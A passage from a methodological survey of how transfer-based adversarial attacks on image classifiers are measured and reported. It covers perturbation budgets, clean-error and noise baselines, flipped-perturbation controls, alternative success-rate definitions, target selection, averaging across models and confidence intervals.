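Zhao and colleagues conclude that all existing transfer attacks make perturbations somewhat more visible. For input diversity, the increase is negligible on the three measures in the table but larger on FID, which compares the overall statistics of the altered images with those of the originals. FID was 33.8 for PGD and 66.1 for input diversity.

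Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this trade-off with ILA, described in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. Larger pixel changes are more visible, so they aimed to enlarge the change in the surrogate's intermediate features instead. Transfer improved, but in Zhao's tests ILA also changed the pixels about a quarter more than PGD did.

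The measures can also disagree. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, had one of the largest RMSDs of the 23 attacks but also the best SSIM, because its perturbations follow the shapes in the picture. Matching attacks by RMSD is fairer than matching them by L∞ alone, but attacks with the same RMSD may not be equally easy to see.

### From one budget to a curve

Most ImageNet transfer studies use a budget of 16/255 because earlier studies did. Researchers often use smaller budgets elsewhere, such as 8/255 for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Zhao, Liu and Larson also tested 8/255 in their targeted comparison, and Wang and colleagues tested budgets as small as 4/255. These three budgets allow each pixel value to change by about 6%, 3% and 1.6% of its full range.

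A smaller budget reduces the risk of damage, but the ranking of attacks can still depend on which single budget the experimenter picks. In Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests at 16/255, BFA did better than AWT, and AWT did better than MEF. At 4/255 the order was reversed. The differences were only a point or two.

A larger change appeared in transfer between adversarially trained classifiers. At 4/255, PGD averaged 5.8% and OPS 5.9%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that such models share weaknesses that even a simple attack can find. At 16/255, PGD averaged 37.2% and OPS, the more elaborate attack, averaged 48.5%.

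Whether a budget is large also depends on the victim models. At 16/255, PGD from a ResNet-50 fooled the three older convolutional networks in Zhao's study 65.3% of the time and the three newer models in Wang's study 6.2% of the time, though the two studies may also have used different numbers of steps.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting the success rate against the budget, with a second curve for the number of steps or queries. They tested 15 attacks on 16 models, most of them with defences, and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the budget or the number of steps. To draw the budget curve, they search for the smallest budget ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. If these values are 3, 5, 9, 14 and 30 for five images, the success rate is 20% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 80% at 16.

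An attack that works at one perturbation size can fail at a larger one, although the binary search used by Dong and colleagues assumes otherwise. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph steadily along VGG-16's gradient and found four separate ranges of size that fooled ResNet-152, with correct answers in between. They therefore checked sizes in small, regular steps. All 100 of their images eventually fooled both models, but some needed an RMSD of about 81, nearly a third of the full pixel range.

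Zhao and colleagues plotted transfer against perturbation budgets from 0 to 32/255 for five generators. These curves take little compute because a trained generator's output can be clipped to any budget. Transfer generally rose with the budget, and GAPF did far better than the other generators at small budgets. The training budget also mattered. The GAP generator did best when trained at between 8/255 and 16/255, and matching its training budget to the test budget did not help.

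A curve also includes results that a researcher might otherwise leave out. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) tested attacks on images that record many wavelengths of light. On one dataset of crops and soils, nothing transferred at the smallest budget, 0.01, and the paper sets that budget aside as uninformative. These zeros don't help rank the attacks, but they do show that the attacks exploited no shared weakness in the models at that perturbation size. The paper suggests that different networks rely on different small parts of the spectrum.

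Transfer rates sometimes barely rise with the perturbation budget. In the medical-image tests of *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the average rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers, as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. The paper infers that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size. But at a budget of zero, the transfer rate must equal the victim models' error rate on unaltered images, so either the rate climbs steeply below 2/255 or many of the errors would occur without the attack.

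## Comparisons with clean images and random noise

An experimenter can find out how many errors would occur without an attack by running the victim model on the original images. This is the simplest of three controls, each of which rules out one more explanation for a high transfer rate:

1. Testing the victim on unaltered images rules out mistakes that it makes anyway.
2. Adding random noise of the same size as the perturbation also rules out mistakes that any change of that size would cause.
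3. Adding a real perturbation after making it useless, by flipping it, shuffling its pixels or moving it to another image, can also rule out mistakes that come from its general character, such as its texture.

### Errors without an attack

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues includes an adversarially trained model among its victims. Untargeted I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 had a success rate of 39.7% on this model, compared with 36.5% on VGG-16, which has no defence. At face value, the defended model appears slightly easier to fool.

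The rate on the adversarially trained model hardly depends on the attack. Admix, which blends other images into the input, reached 41.8% on it, only about two percentage points above I-FGSM. On VGG-16, Admix reached 79.9%, more than double I-FGSM's rate, and on a Swin transformer it reached 58.2%, compared with 15.7% for I-FGSM. Of the 25 targeted attacks that the benchmark tested on the adversarially trained model, 24 produced the target class at most 0.3% of the time.

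Errors the model already made before the attack would explain both patterns. The benchmark counts every wrong label, and its tables have no row for unaltered images. It took the model from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), who showed in *Fast is better than free* that a one-step attack, which takes little compute, is enough for adversarial training. Their method produced two ImageNet models. The one trained at a budget of 2/255 labels 60.9% of the standard validation images correctly, an error rate of 39.1%, and the one trained at 4/255 labels 55.45% correctly, an error rate of about 44.6%. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, and the undefended ResNet-50 in Liu's study had an error rate of only 27.5%.

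The 39.1% is very close to I-FGSM's 39.7%, but this could be a coincidence. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not say which of the two models they used, and they tested it on a different set of 1,000 images, which may be easier than the validation set. Under one weak attack, a classifier protected by a denoiser got only 1.4% of them wrong. On easier images, the second model's error rate could also fall to about 39%. Either way, clean errors probably account for nearly all of the 40%, and a single run on the original images would show whether they do.

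If the clean error rate is c, the measured rate is r and the attack corrects none of the victim's mistakes, then the attack fools this share of the images that the victim had right:

(r − c)/(1 − c)

If the baseline c is 38.4%, the lowest rate for any attack on this model, then I-FGSM fooled about 2% of the images that the model had classified correctly, and OPS, with a measured rate of 60.9%, fooled about 37%. If c is 39.1%, the figures are about 1% and 36%. The measured rate for OPS is about one and a half times the rate for I-FGSM, but the corrected rate is at least 17 times as high. A small error in c can double or halve the corrected rate for a weak attack.

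OPS is also the one exception among the targeted attacks. Its targeted rate was 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, higher than on any of the seven undefended victims (13.0% to 34.3%). The 45.2% may mistakenly include predictions of any wrong label, since a model with a clean error rate near 40% would then produce a figure of about this size.

An undefended victim can show the same pattern. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Information Bottleneck Constraints* (2024) compares twelve untargeted attacks from Inception-v3. Their success rates ranged from 44.2% to 93.4% on Inception-v4, but only from 38.2% to 44.8% on a vision transformer. If the transformer were simply hard to attack, its rates should have been low as well as similar. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, a momentum attack from ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer only 14.5% of the time. The transformer in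 the 2024 paper may have been inaccurate to begin with, or it may have been given images in the wrong format. The error rate on clean images would reveal either problem, but the results table doesn't include it.

### Noise of the same size

Liu and colleagues ran the second control in 2016, using Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent random amount. They made 100 noisy copies of each of their 100 test images at each of eight noise strengths. All five models labelled the original images correctly, so every mistake came from the noise.

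Noise with a standard deviation of 25 had an average RMSD of 23.6, slightly less than 25 because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255. The main untargeted attack had a similar RMSD of about 23. The table compares the two, with the attack's results averaged over the four surrogates other than the victim and the difference given in percentage points.

| Victim | Errors under noise | Errors under attack | Difference |
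|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 16.9% | 74.3% | 57.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 14.5% | 78.0% | 63.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 21.7% | 77.5% | 55.8 |
| VGG-16 | 26.4% | 80.0% | 53.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 33.2% | 88.5% | 55.3 |

GoogLeNet mislabelled 82% of the adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 and 95% of those made on VGG-16. It mislabelled 33% of images under random noise, so noise accounts for a substantial part of the untargeted rate. The attack accounts for most of it, about 49 and 62 percentage points respectively.

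The noise never produced the target class on any model, so Liu's average targeted rate of 1.55%, though very low, compares with a baseline of zero.

Noise causes fewer errors at the perturbation sizes common today. At an RMSD of 14.4, near the maximum for a budget of 16/255, these five models mislabelled 6% to 12% of the noisy images. At 9.7, about the size of a typical PGD perturbation, they mislabelled 3% to 8%. That range includes the 6.2% untargeted rate that Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured for PGD at 16/255. Their victim models were newer and may resist noise better, but without a noise test, 6.2% is weak evidence that anything specific to the attack transferred.

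A low rate can still be well above the baseline, and therefore evidence of transfer, if the perturbation is small enough. Liu's smallest perturbations had an RMSD of about 1.3 and fooled other models 7.9% of the time. Noise nearly four times as large, with an RMSD of 4.9, fooled the five models only 1.6% of the time on average.

### When subtraction misleads

Subtracting the noise rate from the attack rate does not necessarily give the share of images that only the attack can spoil. Let A be the event that the attack fools the victim on an image, and N the event that noise does. Then

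P(A and not N) = P(A) − P(A and N)

Subtraction replaces the last term with P(N), which is correct only if the attack also succeeds on every image that noise spoils. Otherwise the true share is larger. For adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on GoogLeNet, the true share could be from 49% to 67%. The upper limit is the share of noisy images that GoogLeNet still labels correctly. Comparing the adversarial and noise results image by image would narrow the range.

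Subtraction also makes noise-resistant victims look easier to fool, because the attack can add more errors to them. An attack can add at most 67 percentage points on GoogLeNet and 86 on ResNet-101. GoogLeNet is the easiest of the five to fool by the raw rate, but after subtraction it comes fourth and ResNet-101 comes first. The formula used above for clean errors, with the noise rate as c, puts GoogLeNet first again at 83%, ahead of ResNet-101 at 74%. Neither correction is right for every purpose, so a paper should report the noise rate and let readers apply their own correction.

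The noise and the adversarial perturbation also need to be the same size. Liu's noise was slightly larger on average than the attack's perturbations. Interpolating between the noise levels gives GoogLeNet an error rate of about 31% at the attack's exact size, so the 33% is a little too high. The difference is small here, but it could be larger if a study matches noise to the L∞ budget instead of the RMSD. Attacks with the same budget can have very different RMSDs, so noise that fills the budget may be much stronger than the perturbation it is supposed to match.

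Gaussian noise differs in structure from an adversarial perturbation, even when both have the same RMSD. Its pixels vary independently, so it has a fine grain and no larger shapes. Attacks can produce smoother patterns, especially if they blur the gradient. Two patterns with the same RMSD can affect a classifier very differently, even if neither contains anything that the surrogate learned. The noise baseline may therefore understate the damage that a structured pattern would do without containing anything the surrogate learned.

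### The same perturbation upside down

A control made from the perturbation itself avoids this problem. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, which tested whether adversarial examples made on neural networks also affect people. They made targeted examples on ten networks at once, with a perturbation size of 32/255. The images came from three pairs of broad classes, such as cats and dogs, and each perturbation pushed an image towards the other class in its pair. For the control, they turned the perturbation upside down and added it to the same upright image. They first compressed the images' brightness range so that pixel limits would not cut off part of either version of the perturbation.

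They also tested both versions on two networks outside the ensemble, an ordinary ResNet and an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The table shows the results scored in two ways, and each cell gives the range over the three pairs of classes.

| Victim and perturbation | Any wrong label | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, as made | 87–91% | 57–87% |
| ResNet, flipped | 7–15% | 0–1.3% |
| Inception-v3, as made | 83–94% | 74–89% |
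| Inception-v3, flipped | 5–8% | 0–1.5% |

Flipping the perturbation removed almost all of its effect, so its size and general texture cannot explain the high transfer rates. The rates are high partly because Elsayed and colleagues kept only examples that fooled all ten surrogate models, which included models closely related to both victim models. That selection doesn't affect the comparison with the flipped versions, which use the same images and perturbations.

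In the human test, 38 people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and then chose between the two classes. People made some mistakes at this speed even with unaltered pictures, so the test needed a clean baseline. The flipped version was just as important, because a perturbation of 32/255 is visible and might simply make a picture harder to recognize.

People were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. The difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables, and borderline (p = 0.05) for spiders and snakes. It appeared in 22 of 35 participants for pets, 23 of 32 for vegetables and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. For pets, 29 of the 35 were less accurate with the perturbation than with the clean picture, so comparing only with clean pictures would have made the effect look more consistent than it was.

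Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the flip has a weakness because it breaks the alignment between the perturbation and the picture. They noticed that some perturbations disrupted the edges of objects, and an upside-down version would miss those edges. The original perturbation could therefore do more harm than the flipped one even if it contains no features of the target class.

Their other test rules out this objection. They showed people an image from an unrelated class, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation that pushed it towards "dog" or "cat", and offered only those two answers. Both answers were wrong, so damage to the aeroplane could not raise the error rate. If the perturbation had no directed effect, people would choose its target half the time, but they chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of classes. This test used a slightly larger perturbation, 40/255,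 and short viewing times. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

Other ways of disabling a perturbation preserve different properties. Shuffling its pixels keeps the size of every change but destroys the texture, so the result is little better than random noise as a control. Moving the perturbation to another image keeps both the texture and the orientation, but the perturbation may still work there. Liu and colleagues mention that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had found single perturbations that fool a model on many images and also transfer between models. If a moved perturbation causes errors, the experimenter needs to check which labels the victim model gives. Frequent target-class labels suggest that the perturbation contains features of that class, while scattered wrong labels are more consistent with general damage.

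### Which rates need a baseline

A baseline matters much more for an untargeted rate than for a targeted one. The adversarially trained model in the benchmark probably gets nearly 40% of the images wrong without an attack, but its mistakes almost never match the assigned target. Liu's random noise, at the same size as the attack's perturbations, caused error rates of up to 33% but no target-class labels. With 1,000 possible labels, even a targeted rate of 1% or 2% is usually clearly above the baseline, unless the victim often predicts the target classes without an attack.

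This protection weakens as the number of labels falls. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tests models that label an image either manipulated or authentic. The attacks are meant to make manipulated images pass as authentic, so every error is also a targeted success. The paper counts only images that the victim model detected as manipulated before the attack, which excludes errors the model already made but not those that random noise would cause. Noise might cause errors by hiding the faint traces that a detector relies on.

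Recent papers handle clean errors in several ways. For image-caption matching, *A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) counts only matches that were correct before the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used images that every model labelled correctly. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports the average clean accuracy of its victims, which include 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet models. An average is useful for comparing groups, but it can hide a single inaccurate victim. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* and the 2026 benchmark calculate transfer rates over all adversarial examples, although both include adversarially trained victims, for which the clean error rate can matter most.

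These six papers are too few to show how common each practice is. Four of them give the reader some protection against mistaking errors on clean images for successful transfer, but none of the six measures success in a way that accounts for noise. Both controls take little compute, since neither requires gradients and a clean test needs only one pass per image. A noise test with 100 copies of each of 1,000 images would take 100,000 passes per victim model, fewer than the 300,000 forward and backward passes that a 300-step targeted attack needs on the same images.

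## How success is scored and reported

Two experimenters can run the same attack on the same models and images but publish different transfer rates because they count different images and outcomes. Suppose an attacker takes 1,000 ImageNet photographs, assigns each a target class, and uses a surrogate model to make a targeted adversarial example from each. Before the attack, the surrogate labels 800 of the photographs correctly and the victim model labels 750 correctly. The table groups the images by which models were right before the attack and counts the labels afterwards.

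| Right before the attack | Images | Surrogate wrong | Victim wrong | Both wrong | Target class on surrogate | Target class on victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 700 | 630 | 280 | 270 | 560 | 56 |
| Surrogate only | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 8 |
| Victim only | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Neither | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 120 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 550 | 530 | 800 | 80 |

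The victim outputs the target class only when the surrogate does too. When the experimenter runs the attack directly on the victim for comparison, 560 of the 700 images in the first row get a wrong label and 448 get the target class.

### Which images to count

Write R for "both models labelled the original correctly". After the attack, W_s and W_v mean that the surrogate or the victim gives a wrong label, and T_s and T_v mean that it gives the target class. Five common rules produce these rates:

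| Rule | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| All images | P(W_v) = 550/1,000 = 55.0% | P(T_v) = 80/1,000 = 8.0% |
| Clean-correct subset | P(W_v given R) = 280/700 = 40.0% | P(T_v given R) = 56/700 = 8.0% |
| Conditional on success on the surrogate | P(W_v given R and W_s) = 270/630 = 42.9% | P(T_v given R and T_s) = 56/560 = 10.0% |
| Joint | P(R and W_s and W_v) = 270/1,000 = 27.0% | P(R and T_s and T_v) = 56/1,000 = 5.6% |
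| Normalised by the direct attack | 40.0%/80.0% = 50.0% | 8.0%/64.0% = 12.5% |

The first rule measures how often the victim is wrong on attacked images, for whatever reason, which may be what someone who runs the victim system wants to know. It is a poor measure of transfer because 25 of the 55 percentage points are mistakes that the victim made before the attack. The targeted rate is the same under the first two rules because the victim's own mistakes rarely match the assigned target.

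Scoring on the clean-correct subset measures the share of the victim's correct answers that the attack spoils. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) required only the surrogate and the victim to classify the original image correctly. Wang and colleagues required every model in the comparison to do so, which keeps the images the same for all pairs but makes the subset depend on the weakest model. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) compared seven models, including the old and inaccurate AlexNet and SqueezeNet. Only 19,025 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images were classified correctly by all seven. These images are easy even for a weak network, and an attack may do worse on them than on the other 62%.

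Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, report the victim model's accuracy on the adversarial examples instead of a success rate. They do this to make new victims easier to add, since a success rate often requires every victim to classify the original images correctly. All their original victims labelled the 5,000 test images correctly, so an accuracy of 42.4% means an untargeted transfer rate of 57.6%. A victim added later may misclassify some of the original images, and its accuracy would then reflect those errors as well as the ones caused by the attack.

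### Requiring success on the surrogate

The conditional rule measures how likely an example that works on the surrogate is to work on the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues report it as uTR (untargeted transfer rate) and tTR (targeted transfer rate), alongside the plain rates, which they call "error" and "tSuc".

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) formally defines the same two conditional probabilities and argues against the joint probability, which *TRS* uses. The joint probability is the share of all images for which both models are right at first and the attack then fools both. It therefore depends on how accurate the models are and how strong the attack is on the surrogate. Adding another 1,000 photographs to the example, all mislabeled by both models from the start, halves the joint rate to 13.5% but leaves the conditional rate at 42.9%.

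The conditional rate still depends on the attack's strength, because the attack determines which images remain in the denominator. A weak attack might fool the surrogate on only 70 of the 700 images and the victim on 49 of those 70. Its conditional rate would be 70%, far above the original attack's 42.9%, but it would spoil only 7% of the victim's correct answers. The few images that a weak attack can spoil are probably easy to spoil on any model.

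Something similar happened in an early ImageNet study, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made adversarial examples from 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255, using three attacks: the one-step FGSM, the basic iterative method, and an iterative least-likely method, which targets the surrogate's lowest-scoring label. The filtered rate is the victim's error rate on the images that the surrogate labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The unfiltered rate is the victim's error rate on all 1,000. The table gives both rates, in percent, for two Inception-v3 networks that differ in their random starting weights. "Top-5" means that a model is wrong only if the true label is missing from its five highest-scoring labels.

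| Attack | Top-1, filtered | Top-1, unfiltered | Top-5, filtered | Top-5, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56 | 52 | 50 | 28 |
| Basic iterative | 46 | 51 | 15 | 17 |
| Iterative least-likely | 13 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Filtering lowers the top-1 rate of the least-likely method from 32% to 13%. Networks of this kind mislabel about 22% of ordinary images. If 13% of the remaining 78% transfer, that adds about 10 points, which brings the total to the unfiltered 32%.

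Filtering raises the rate for FGSM because it removes the 35% of examples that the surrogate still labelled correctly. Across the twelve pairs of different models, FGSM leads the basic iterative method by 10 to 21 points with filtering, but by only 1 to 10 points without it. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice against an unknown model, and both scores support that ranking.

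An attacker can filter this way by testing each example on the surrogate and sending only those that work. The filtered rate therefore applies to an attacker who can choose among many images, while the rate over all attempts is more relevant to someone who needs one particular photograph to succeed.

Their written criterion mentions a correct label on the original only for the surrogate. If the victim doesn't also have to label the original correctly, some of its ordinary mistakes count as transfer. In the invented example, this version of the filter keeps 720 images (630 + 90), and the victim mislabels 360 of them, so the rate is 50.0% instead of 42.9%.

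A transfer rate can also rise because fewer examples fool the surrogate, so it helps to report both the numerator and the denominator. Kurakin and colleagues reported both when they doubled the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255. The number of examples that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the victim grew by more than 20%, so the transfer rate rose because of the numerator.

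### Dividing by the victim's white-box rate

The normalised rate answers "How much of the damage that a direct attack could do does the transferred attack achieve?" Wang and colleagues call it nTASR, for normalised transfer attack success rate:

nTASR = transfer rate / white-box success rate on the victim

Dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack gives a normalised rate, which is used to compare victims that differ in how well they resist attack. In one comparison, PGD examples from an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, at a budget of 4/255, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 6.8% of the time and an adversarially trained ViT-B 7.4% of the time. A direct attack succeeded on 32.2% of images for the ResNet-50 and 42.0% for the ViT-B. The normalised rate is therefore higher for the ResNet-50 (21.1%) than for the ViT-B (17.6%), although its raw transfer rate is lower.

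Normalising also shrinks the gap between the two directions of transfer in one pair of models. The transfer rate from the ResNet-50 to the ConvNeXt-B was 1.4%, about a fifth of the 6.8% in the other direction. But a direct attack on the ConvNeXt-B succeeded only 14.2% of the time, so the normalised rate was 9.9%, nearly half of the 21.1% in the other direction. Much of the gap in the raw rates therefore reflects how hard the ConvNeXt-B is to fool, even with a direct attack.

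The ratio becomes unreliable when the direct attack is weak. Wang and colleagues also tested transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained one. PGD fooled the victim on 2 of 500 images (0.4%) and P2FA on 3 (0.6%), while the direct attacks succeeded 32.2% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. The normalised rate is therefore 1.2% for PGD and 30% for P2FA, a 24-fold difference that comes from one extra image and P2FA's very low direct success rate. Wang and colleagues exclude cases where the white-box rate is zero, but a rate close to zero causes almost the same problem. A paper that reports nTASR should also report the two rates used to calculate it.

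### Which outcomes count as success

A top-5 rule makes untargeted success harder, because the attack has to push the true label out of the victim's top five, and targeted success easier, because the target only has to enter the top five. Suppose that among the 700 images in the first row of the example, the true label leaves the top five 105 times and the target enters it 140 times. The untargeted rate falls from 40.0% to 15.0%, and the targeted rate rises from 8.0% to 20.0%. The targeted rate is now higher than the untargeted rate, which is impossible under a top-1 rule. This can happen under a top-5 rule because a victim that ranks the true label first and the target fourth counts as a targeted success and an untargeted failure.

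Switching to the top-5 rule affects some attacks more than others. In Kurakin and colleagues' filtered results, the basic iterative method drops from 46% to 15%, while FGSM drops only from 56% to 50%. This is again partly because of the filter, which also uses the top-5 rule and leaves FGSM with a smaller set of images that it spoiled badly. Without the filter, FGSM drops to 28% under the top-5 rule.

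For a targeted attack, the experimenter must also decide whether to count only predictions of the target label or all errors. Kurakin and colleagues aimed the least-likely method at a specific label but counted any wrong label as a transfer, so their 13% is an untargeted rate. The rate could have been far lower if they had counted only predictions of the target label.

The same choice can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues trained small classifiers to judge whether the surrogate's internal features look like those of a given class, then altered images until they did. One variant, FDA+ms, also makes the features look less like the true class, and another, FDA+fd, moves them as far as possible from where they started. Both are targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the victim made any error and how often it gave the target class, in percent.

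| Surrogate → victim | FDA+ms, any error | FDA+fd, any error | FDA+ms, target class | FDA+fd, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 91.9 | 81.2 | 21.7 | 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 15.9 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 10.2 | 15.9 |

On every pair, FDA+ms causes more errors but FDA+fd produces the target class more often, so a paper that reported only one of the two scores could rank either attack first. In the first row, 24% of the errors from FDA+ms match the target, compared with 36% for FDA+fd.

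Ozbulak and colleagues define an untargeted transfer differently, as an example that is given a wrong label other than the target. Excluding the 56 target hits from the 280 errors in the example would lower the untargeted rate from 40.0% to 32.0%. Under this definition, an attack that hits the target more often can have a lower untargeted rate.

### Errors close to the true label

ImageNet has 130 classes for dogs and their relatives, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the victim confuse two similar breeds. Ozbulak and colleagues measured how often untargeted transfers are of this kind. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD with a large budget of 38/255, and tested every pair of their seven models in both directions. This gave 289,244 successful transfers. In 71.1% of them, the wrong label was already among the victim's top five for the original image, and in 59.6% it was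 among the top three. If the errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, only 0.4% would fall in the top five.

They also sorted the errors using ImageNet's hierarchy of classes:

| Group of the original image | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% |

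Larger groups have a higher share of errors within the group partly because they contain more of the possible wrong labels, but this explains only a little of the difference. If errors were spread evenly over all the wrong labels, about 13% of those on canines and about 6% of those on birds would stay within the group.

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many untargeted successes are plausible misclassifications, and they question whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign. They give strong evidence that most errors in this experiment were labels similar to the correct ones. The attack may still have caused those errors, since all seven models labelled every original image correctly. Testing whether random noise would produce the same confusions requires a noise baseline.

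Two details of the method may raise the share of nearby errors. The researchers checked the models at every step of the attack, and an image that has only just left the true class is likely to be in a neighbouring one. They also counted an image once for every attack and pair of models it transferred between, up to 84 times, so the images that transfer most easily carry the most weight.

Suppose an experimenter counts only errors outside the true label's group, and 196 of the 280 errors in the example fall inside it. The remaining 84 give an untargeted rate of 12.0%, compared with 40.0% when any wrong label counts. The result depends on how broad the groups are and on which images are tested, because this rule excludes more of the errors in a test set made up mostly of dogs than in one made up mostly of machinery. The score is informative only if the paper specifies the grouping and reports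 the ordinary rate alongside it.

### How the attacker picks the target

A targeted rate also depends on which target classes the experimenter assigns. Zhao, Liu and Larson varied the target from the label that ranked second on the original image to the one that ranked last, and measured the targeted transfer rate, in percent, for three losses:

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
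|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

Of the three losses, cross-entropy performs best when the target is the second-ranked label and worst at every other rank in the table. The order has reversed by the tenth label. An experimenter who always targeted the second-ranked label would therefore recommend the wrong loss for nearly every other target.

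Papers mostly use one of three rules for choosing targets. One picks each image's target at random from the 999 wrong labels. Half of these rank below about 500th, so the row for the 500th label is a rough guide to the typical case. Another uses the least-likely label, which is the hardest case in the table. Success there is good evidence that an attack can reach remote targets, but weaker evidence of what an attacker would achieve with a target they wanted.

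The third rule uses a small fixed set, often ten classes, because some attacks need separate training for each target. Inkawhich and colleagues first took images from ten randomly chosen classes, including "grey owl", "cannon" and "parachute", and aimed each image at the other nine. FDA+fd averaged 34% from DenseNet-121 and 18% from ResNet-50. They then trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes and gave each image a random target. The averages were 30% and 20%, so the ten classes were a fair sample in this case. The 34% may still be slightly too high, because they used the same ten-class tests to pick the best layer of the surrogate to attack.

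A small set of target labels is riskier when the experimenter picks it by hand, or when victims often predict one of its labels by mistake. In the invented example, suppose targets in the upper half of the victim's ranking account for 42 hits on 350 images, and targets in the lower half account for 14 hits on another 350. A paper that used only upper-half targets would report a success rate of 12.0%, compared with 4.0% for a paper that used only lower-half targets.

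### Averaging over models

A single reported transfer rate usually averages over several models, and the choice of average can change which attack looks best. Li and colleagues' benchmark used each of ten models as a surrogate and tested every attack on the other nine, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They report the mean over surrogates and the results for the best and worst surrogates. The table converts their accuracies to untargeted transfer rates for a strong basic attack, with and without TAP, a method that also disturbs the surrogate's internal features.

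| Attack | Best surrogate | Mean | Worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 67.3% | 57.6% | 41.4% |
| Basic attack with TAP | 72.7% | 48.5% | 31.1% |

TAP helps an attacker who knows which surrogate works well with it, but harms one who picks a surrogate at random. LinBP, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network, varies even more between surrogates. Its success rate was 81.2% with a ConvNeXt-B surrogate and 9.9% with an EfficientNetV2-M.

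The best-surrogate score is relevant to security because an attacker can try several surrogates on their own models before choosing one. The score is too optimistic if the experimenter picks the best surrogate using results from the victims in the final test. The worst-surrogate score can mislead when methods are tested on different sets of surrogates. One method, PNA, works only on transformers, so its worst score covers four surrogates while the basic attack's covers ten. PNA's worst transfer rate was 68.5%, compared with 41.4% for the basic attack. On the same four transformers, the basic attack's worst rate was 54.8%, so about half of PNA's apparent lead came from leaving out the other six surrogates.

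An average over victim models can also hide large differences between them. GAPF, a trained generator in the same benchmark, had a mean untargeted rate of 47.1% over ten victims. The individual rates ranged from 13.9% on the transformer DeiT-B to 93.8% on VGG-19, and few were near the mean.

### Choice of images and uncertainty

The choice of source images can affect transfer rates as much as the choice of models. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, a companion study by Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), used noise and contrast changes to divide its images into roughly equal groups of "fragile" and "hard" ones. PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 44.2% of the fragile images and 14.2% of the hard ones. For a momentum attack the rates were 81.9% and 54.9%, and for Carlini and Wagner's attack 23.7% and 3.7%. With the same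 models and attacks, choosing fragile images over hard ones could therefore triple PGD's rate and raise Carlini and Wagner's sixfold.

With randomly chosen images, a confidence interval shows how far the rate might move with another sample. For a rate p measured on n images, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On the 700 clean-correct images of the example, this gives an untargeted rate of 40.0% ± 3.6 points and a targeted rate of 8.0% ± 2.0 points. The sample size in this calculation is the number of images left after filtering. Kurakin and colleagues began with 1,000 images, but the surrogate classified only about 430 of them correctly before FGSM and incorrectly after it, so the 56% filtered rate is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction.

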